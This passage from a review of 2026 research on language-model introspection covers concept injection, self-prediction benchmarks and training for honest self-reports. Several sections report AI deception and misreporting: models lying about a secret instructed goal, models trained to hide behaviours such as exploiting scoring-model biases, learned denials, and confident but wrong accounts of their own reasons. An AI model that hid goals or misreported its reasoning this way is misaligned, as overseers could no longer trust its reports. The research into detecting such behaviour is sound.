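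This resembles the choice-blindness study, in which people justified choosing a face they had not chosen. The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" was grounded, because the claim changed with the model's earlier internal activity, but the reason it gave was confabulated. The result also counts against Sarkar's premise that a model has no access to how it produced an answer, because nothing in the text revealed the injection.

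### Real detection, invented content

Lindsey's main measure required a model both to detect an injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored the two separately. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts and excluded incoherent answers from the rates. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer and Llama detected 31.7%, but neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. Neither falsely reported an injection in control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

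When Qwen named the wrong concept, the word was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default noun, because the model gives it a probability of 97% when prompted to "Name a word".

An answer such as "Yes, I detect a thought about apples" can therefore be only half grounded in the model's internal state. The "yes" depends on the injection, but the model might have said "apple" whatever concept was injected. Someone who checked only whether there was an injection would find the model accurate, and might then trust the invented concept too.

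Other experiments by Lederman and Mahowald suggest that Qwen detects an injection first and identifies its content later. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared around the twelfth word of an answer, while correct ones came later, on average around the forty-third word for injections at one of the layers tested. The continuing injection apparently takes time to push the model away from its default guess.

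Naming an injected concept correctly is weak evidence that a model has read its own state, because injecting the concept "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread" anyway. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested this in models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and never reported one that hadn't happened, but it named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. That rose to 8.7% when the prompt tested only whether the injection influenced what the model said. Of the models that followed this second prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts.

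Some of the detections may not be real either. At one setting where Qwen seemed to detect injections well, it also reported, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers it was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald based their later experiments on layers where it reported its own injections clearly more often than another model's.

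### The circuit behind the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Features they call gates promote the answer "no" and are most active when the network is undisturbed. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to disturbances in a particular direction. They suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

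To test this account, the researchers reset the gates to their undisturbed levels during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the disturbed levels into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had much less effect on whether the model could name the concept when the researchers wrote the start of its answer. Naming depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits the separation that Lederman and Mahowald found.

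The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The post-trained version detected about as many injections at the same strength but made no false reports. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, false reports were still common after the model learned to imitate good answers. They nearly disappeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

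The effect seems to depend on training with comparisons between answers, because training on the better answers alone did not produce it. Training data from any single subject area produced some of the effect, and no one area was necessary, so the model did not need training on introspection. This somewhat supports the training account, because a kind of self-report that developers had probably never checked became more accurate as a side effect of other training.

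But post-training can also hide what a model detects. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity pattern associated with refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect in trials where a model wrongly denied an injection. Its middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" at least ten times more strongly than in control trials, but the last layers suppressed this. A model's statement that it notices nothing may therefore be a learned denial that isn't grounded in its internal state.

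Macar and colleagues relied on an approximate copy of the network and on another model to grade the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues avoided both in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models answer with a position or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so a model could not draw on words it had already written.

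The three models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing, though the test used the concepts each model had done best on in earlier trials. Zou and colleagues then examined attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. One group of heads controlled whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers gave these later heads activity from an injection at a different position, the model usually reported that position instead.

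### Could the model be noticing any oddity?

In small models, an injection can produce a "yes" even when the model hasn't detected it. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injected thought, and also asked it unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections shifted the model toward "yes" by the same amount on both kinds of question. This bias can't explain the results for Opus 4.1, which passed a similar control, or those of Zou and colleagues, whose models had to choose a position.

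Singh and colleagues argue that even a model with no such bias may be detecting oddities in general rather than monitoring its own states. They added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B both detected real injections but also labeled some of these prompts as injections.

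The researchers then offered "text manipulation" as a third choice. Llama performed near chance, and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither could reliably distinguish a strange prompt from a change to its internal activity. Gemma's result could also reflect the new wording. It now missed injections it had detected before, and Singh and colleagues found that models were sensitive to the task's phrasing.

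Their objection is stronger against a second kind of test, called biofeedback. Researchers calculate a label for each sentence from the model's internal activity, show the model some labeled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did about as well as the model. When they derived the labels in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. Inference from the input can account for all of this result.

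An explanation based on the text alone can't account for concept injection, because the text is identical with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that the two-choice test requires information from inside the network. As with self-prediction, they object that using internal states isn't the same as monitoring them. A model that judges the mood of a film review reads its own representation of the review, but nobody calls that introspection. They say behavior alone can't establish that a model has a separate monitoring process.

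Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change does count as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for the question of confabulation, because a report based on a general oddity detector is still grounded, since it would change if the disturbance went away. The objection does limit what a user can learn from such a report, because a model that detects only that something is unusual can't identify whether the cause was a strange prompt, an injection or its own reasoning.

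### Information that never reaches the answer

A model may fail to report a state because it lacks the information or because it doesn't use it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, separated the two possibilities. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity while it read one of them, and asked it which one. On the same trials, they tested whether a probe could identify the sentence from the model's activity just before it answered.

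| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Early in training, therefore, the probe could recover the information almost perfectly, but the model did not use it in its answers. The probe had an advantage because it learned from 288 labeled trials, while the model saw no examples. The model later learned to answer well without any post-training, unlike the base models that failed Macar and colleagues' test. However, the tasks differ, because a model that has to choose a sentence can't give a false alarm or answer "no" by default.

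The probe also did better than chance on untrained networks with random weights. In one test it identified the disturbed sentence 31.5% of the time, and 21.5% after another 256 tokens of text. A disturbance evidently leaves traces that spread through any network of this design. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task by using an easily available signal, so its success doesn't show that it can report other parts of its computation.

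*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could tell when someone had altered their computation. None did better than chance. Probes detected the alterations in two of the models, with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so those models contained a signal that their answers didn't use. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but reported less confidence when there had been an alteration, which suggests that its stated confidence was partly grounded in its internal state.

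A similar gap affects reports that sound emotional. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave models an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the models' behavior, and researchers could still decode it at the point where the answer formed. But the models did not report it more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. So a model's denial of pain is weak evidence that such a state is absent. The experiments don't address whether the state involves any feeling.

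### Do larger models detect more?

Within a model family, larger models often do better. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At their best settings, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than guessing, the 3-billion model was right about 65% of the time, and the 8-billion model about 88%. In a related test, three Gemma models had to pick which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and their accuracy rose with size from about 85% to 95%.

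These figures come from the layer and strength that suited each model best. When the researchers averaged over all layers and strengths in a ten-sentence version, the three Llama models scored 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. The larger models could locate injections very accurately, but only under a narrow range of conditions.

Across model families, size is a poor predictor of how well a model detects injections. In the test by Zou and colleagues, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters located injections more accurately than a Llama model with 8 billion. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 70B often did. Ferrara's models performed at chance up to 15 billion parameters. Post-training and the form of the question seem to matter at least as much as size. None of these comparisons includes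 a frontier model from 2026.

The tests with the clearest trend also measure only whether a model can identify where an injection occurred or how strong it was. They don't show whether larger models invent less about its content. A model could become much better at detecting injections and still make up an answer such as "apple" when asked what was injected.

### Injected and ordinary states

Models never encounter concept injection in training or normal use, so Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results apply to natural conditions. A model that detects an injected concept may still be unable to report the ordinary processing that leads to its answers.

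Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues that models can't accurately report some ordinary internal states unless developers train them to. For example, many models contain groups of specialized subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. A user could ask which expert a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat". The question has a definite answer, but training on text never shows the model its own internal states, so it can't learn to connect the right words with them.

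Models seem better at reporting concepts they are using to reason. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes activity patterns, collectively called the J-space, that each make Claude more likely to say a particular word later. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently, the pattern for "soccer" appeared before it answered "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

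This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers chose patterns that tend to make Claude say the corresponding words. But the patterns also affect reasoning. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represented "spider" internally without writing it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The concepts Claude can name on request are therefore among those it uses to reach answers, which makes grounded reports about reasons possible in principle.

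The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and Claude is less able to report the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, notes that the method identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token.

One experiment shows how a model's report could draw on its J-space and still miss the process that produced its output. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then named the language as French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's two routes for adding 36 and 59 also lay outside its reportable activity, it might be able to name some of its thoughts but not describe how it did the sum.

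## Does training on checkable self-reports carry over to other self-reports?

Training a model on self-reports that researchers can check improves other reports of the same type, and sometimes reports of different types. The gains usually shrink as the new reports become less like the training examples. The training and relocation accounts differ mainly on whether honesty spreads from checked claims to unchecked ones, so these experiments are more relevant to the dispute than comparisons between large and small models.

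### How a self-report gets a training label

To reward true self-reports, developers need to know which reports are true, and they can find out by experiment. They run the model, change something in its input or its internal activity, run it again and record the difference. Suppose a model answers B when a question ends with "Hint: B", and A when the hint is deleted. If asked whether its answer would change without the hint, the model should reply "yes, to A". Because the correct reply depends on what the model does, a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, scores badly wherever the two differ.

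Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what text activates a feature inside the network, to predict what happens when researchers copy internal activity from one prompt into another (for instance, from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris), and to predict the effect of removing a hint. For each task, they compared a model trained to explain itself with a different model trained on the same labels. The scores below are out of 100.

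| Explanation | Model explained | Trained on itself | Different model, same training | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates a feature | Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3 8B) | 40 |
| Effect of changing internal activity | Qwen3 8B | 64 | 54 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3 8B | 83 | 58 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 9 |

Training made the largest difference, but models also explained themselves better than the other model explained them, and they needed less data to do it. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the feature task, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

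This advantage may come from how closely the explainer's internal activity resembles the target's, as Song and colleagues argued about self-prediction. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B described its features as well as it did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse, scoring 64, but improved to 74 when the researchers gave it a better starting translation between the two models' internal activity.

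Li and colleagues trained and tested each kind of explanation separately, so they showed that training carries over to new examples but didn't test whether it carries over to new kinds of explanation. The feature explainer generalized somewhat further, since it was trained only on single features but could also describe the model's whole activity at a given word.

### Following current behavior instead of old labels

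Training a model to explain itself can change its behavior, which makes some of the training labels outdated. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model then repeats the old labels or describes its current behavior. They trained Qwen3 8B to predict how its response would change if part of the prompt were removed. In separate experiments, that part was a hint on an exam question, an instruction framing a moral dispute, or a description of the user's role in a request the model might refuse.

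The researchers also penalized changes in the model's ordinary behavior. Its behavior still changed somewhat, so some labels no longer described it. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its current behavior rather than the labels 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral disputes and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its behavior changed much more, and its explanations fit the old behavior better than the new.

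This is good evidence of grounding, because the explanations changed with the behavior while the labels stayed the same. Changes inside the network that altered the model's answers to hinted questions also tended to alter its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the version trained without the penalty.

The labels apparently have to agree with the current behavior often enough during training. When Guo and colleagues made some labels wrong at random, explanations followed current behavior if at least 70% of labels were right, but their accuracy collapsed at 60%. Labels from a Llama model also worked, although they matched Qwen's original labels only 53% of the time, so 70% isn't a general threshold. With the Llama labels, explanations still fit Qwen's own behavior best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

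In a further test, the model had to explain newly learned behavior. While it trained on explanations about exam questions, it also learned answers to nonsense questions in the same format, without explanations. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its responses to these questions and 79.8% of its responses to nonsense questions it had never seen. A version that had not learned the nonsense answers could predict these responses only at chance. However, every explanation was about whether removing a hint would change the answer, and Guo and colleagues leave transfer between different domains to future work.

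### Nine questions about a model's own behavior

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, by Zeng, Assis and Wang, covers more kinds of question, with a benchmark of nine tasks based on math, coding, safety and social-bias datasets. They use "self-modeling" to mean a model's ability to answer questions about its own behavior, whether or not it uses internal information.

| Question to the model | Form of answer |
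|---|---|
| Will this change to the prompt change your answer? | Yes or no |
| How likely is this change to alter your output? | Number |
| Which of three changes is most likely to alter your answer? | Choice |
| Which part of the prompt, if removed, would affect your output most? | Choice |
| What edit would change a given feature of your answer? | Text |
| What will your full output be? | Text |
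| How likely is a given feature to appear in your output? | Number |
| How likely are you to answer this correctly? | Number |
| How confident were you in your answer to this prompt? | Number |

Accuracy alone would be misleading, because a model can score 0.95 on the first task by always saying no if prompt changes alter its answer only 5% of the time. The researchers therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which uses the overall distribution of the model's behavior but no information about the particular question. For yes-or-no questions, the dummy always gives the more common answer. The difference between the two scores is the model's skill, and a skill of zero means the model does no better than the dummy.

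The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Rankings varied by task and did not simply follow general capability. On the first task, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several stronger frontier models. The measure may explain part of this, because a model whose answers change 5% of the time can have a skill of at most 0.05, even if it predicts itself perfectly.

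Some individual self-predictions were still badly wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. When asked, both models said the statement would not change their answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about its reasons. A problem asked how many hours two people would need to finish a puzzle, then told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Opus ignored this instruction and answered 1 in all five attempts. Its answers stayed the same without the instruction, but all of them changed without the request for an answer in hours. Opus still said the instruction had mattered most, which was a plausible explanation because such an instruction ought to matter.

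### What reinforcement learning improved

Zeng and colleagues then trained models on this kind of question. They took prompts from about 100 other datasets and had a second model propose changes to them. They ran the target model on both versions of each prompt to get the labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate self-reports.

Training on a mixture of tasks raised average skill in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and it also helped Qwen3 4B and 32B. None of the four test datasets was used in training, which means the gains carried over to new subject matter.

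Researchers tested transfer between tasks by training copies of Llama on one task each and evaluating them on others. Many copies improved on tasks they had not trained on, but the gains were uneven. The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, did not transfer reliably, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this.

A harder test of transfer used long simulated conversations. The researchers changed something partway through a conversation and trained each model to predict how a judge would rate its behavior by the end. Training only on this task raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B and Llama on the original benchmark but lowered the score of Qwen3 8B.

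The researchers do not call these gains introspection because models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behavior. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama model could. How well a model explained behavior seemed to depend at least as much on its general ability as on whether the behavior was its own.

This appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that Qwen explained itself much better than Llama did. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can predict what it would answer without a hint by answering the question, which gives it an advantage over an outsider. In the comparison between Qwen and Llama in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, the task was instead to say how often a change would alter the output across repeated attempts, which a single answer can't show.

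### Where the gains stop

Blandfort and Pawar found a similar limit. As described earlier, training a model to predict single answers did not help it predict its general tendencies. Training on rates of behavior did help with some other tendencies. After Gemma 4 31B was trained on how often it agreed with various statements, the correlation between its reports of demographic bias and its behavior rose by 0.41. But the training also made Gemma more like other models, so the correlation between their average behavior and Gemma's rose by 0.12. About 0.29 of the gain was therefore specific to Gemma's self-reports. The corresponding gains for three other models were only 0.07 to 0.14, and reports about exam knowledge and giving in to users did not consistently improve.

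Small differences between training and test can also matter. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded written reasoning that helped another model predict how the answer would change. They used cues such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored one option. After training, a monitor reading the reasoning scored 35 points higher at detecting a cue's influence, on a 100-point scale that also penalizes false alarms. But the improvement did not carry over to cues against an option instead of for it.

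They also rewarded reasoning that helped predict answers to more varied, related questions, which raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. This is close to the test that Mayne and colleagues proposed for the incentive explanation. The result suggests that rewarding informative explanations may not be enough to raise explanation quality above its plateau. However, it comes from short training runs, usually on 1,000 questions, and concerns reasoning written before the answer.

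### Training models to admit mistakes and hidden goals

The widest transfer comes from confession training. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. The model answered a factual question correctly in half of them and wrongly in the rest. It learned to reply honestly when the user asked whether the answer was true.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal and told it not to reveal the goal. For example, it had to arrange travel for visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. The original model never admitted to having a secret goal. After training, the model almost always admitted it when asked directly, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs where it had no secret goal. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Questions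 about whether its behavior was harmful worked less well.

This shows that honesty about factual errors can carry over to a very different kind of admission. But the model could read the secret goal in its instructions, so the original model's denials were lies rather than confabulations, and the training made the model more willing to disclose what it could already access. It confessed to its instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reports for which a model lacks ready access to the truth.

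Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested models' reports of behavior they had learned in training. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to behave in a known way, such as downplaying fire risks. Then they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behavior. They tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide different behaviors. With it, 50 of them correctly described their behavior at least once. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

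Accuracy fell sharply when the behaviors were less like those in training. An adapter for Qwen3 14B trained on seven categories of behavior correctly described new behaviors from those categories in 64% of responses. On the 56 hidden-behavior models, its accuracy reached only 10% with five training categories, and adding more did not improve it. The adapter for Llama revealed 16 of 52 behaviors in a model with a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of scoring models, but it never revealed the goal itself.

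The training also created new confabulations, often causing models that lacked the behaviors used in training to claim them anyway. The researchers chose their main adapter partly because it performed best overall, and used a different adapter for one test because that adapter did better on it. The results may therefore overstate how well the method would work on behaviors chosen after training.

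*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that trained reports sometimes go beyond the examples a model learned from. One model's report described the general behavior of giving false information, rather than just repeating an example such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese. This matters because a developer already has the training examples and needs to know what else the model learned from them.

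### Model size and trainability

Larger models seem to benefit more from training on self-reports, even where size alone doesn't help. Shenoy and colleagues found that Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described their implanted behaviors less than 10% of the time without an adapter trained on self-reports. With the adapter, accuracy rose with model size from 38% to 77%. Hase and Potts also found that larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training but improved more with it.

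These results fit the training account, but the comparison of adapters across model sizes tested new behaviors from the same categories used in training, so it doesn't show whether honesty also generalizes further in larger models, to very different self-reports.

### Faithful reports without training on reports

Accurate self-reports can also emerge when researchers train only the behavior. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026) trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five features of a product, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The researchers never told the model these weights or trained it to report them.

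The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report the weights behind its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the weights inferred from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those it was using. By step 3,000, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The weights were random, so the model could not have worked them out from common sense.

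Only the largest of five Qwen3 models began to recover accurate reports in this way, which suggests that size helps. But a 14-billion-parameter model also reported much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

They then looked for a sign of faithful reporting inside the network. They trained 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, but only one model in each pair reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated which added weights contributed to its choices and which to its reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns.

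This method doesn't require anyone to know whether a report is true, so it could eventually help with claims that nobody can check. For now, the scores overlap too much to classify individual models. Some of the difference in scores may also come from the checkpoints, because all the accurate reporters started from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from another. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't draw on the process they describe.

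### How far the training has carried

The table orders the main results roughly by how much the test differed from the training.

| What changed | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Effects of hints, Li and colleagues | Other questions from the same exams | 83% correct, against 9% untrained |
| New behavior | Effects of hints, Guo and colleagues | Newly learned nonsense answers | 80% to 91% correct |
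| New type of cue | Cues favoring an answer, Hase and Potts | Cues against an answer | No transfer |
| New task | One self-modeling task, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* | Other self-modeling tasks | Many gains, but uneven |
| New level of generality | Single answers, Blandfort and Pawar | General tendencies | Almost no gain |
| New kind of self-report | Factual errors, Li, Phuong and Tan | Secret goals in the instructions | Near-perfect detection |

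Confession training transferred furthest, probably because the model already had the information and only had to disclose it. Transfer was weaker when the model had to work out something about itself, such as how often it behaves in a certain way. How much the new self-reports differ from the trained ones therefore doesn't predict transfer on its own.

None of these studies tested whether training a model to explain its answers also makes it more truthful about work it has finished, such as whether it ran the tests. They also didn't test whether training on checkable reports improves reports of ordinary internal states, such as a passing thought. The experiments trained open models or GPT-4.1, so they don't show how far honesty would carry over in the most capable models of late 2026.
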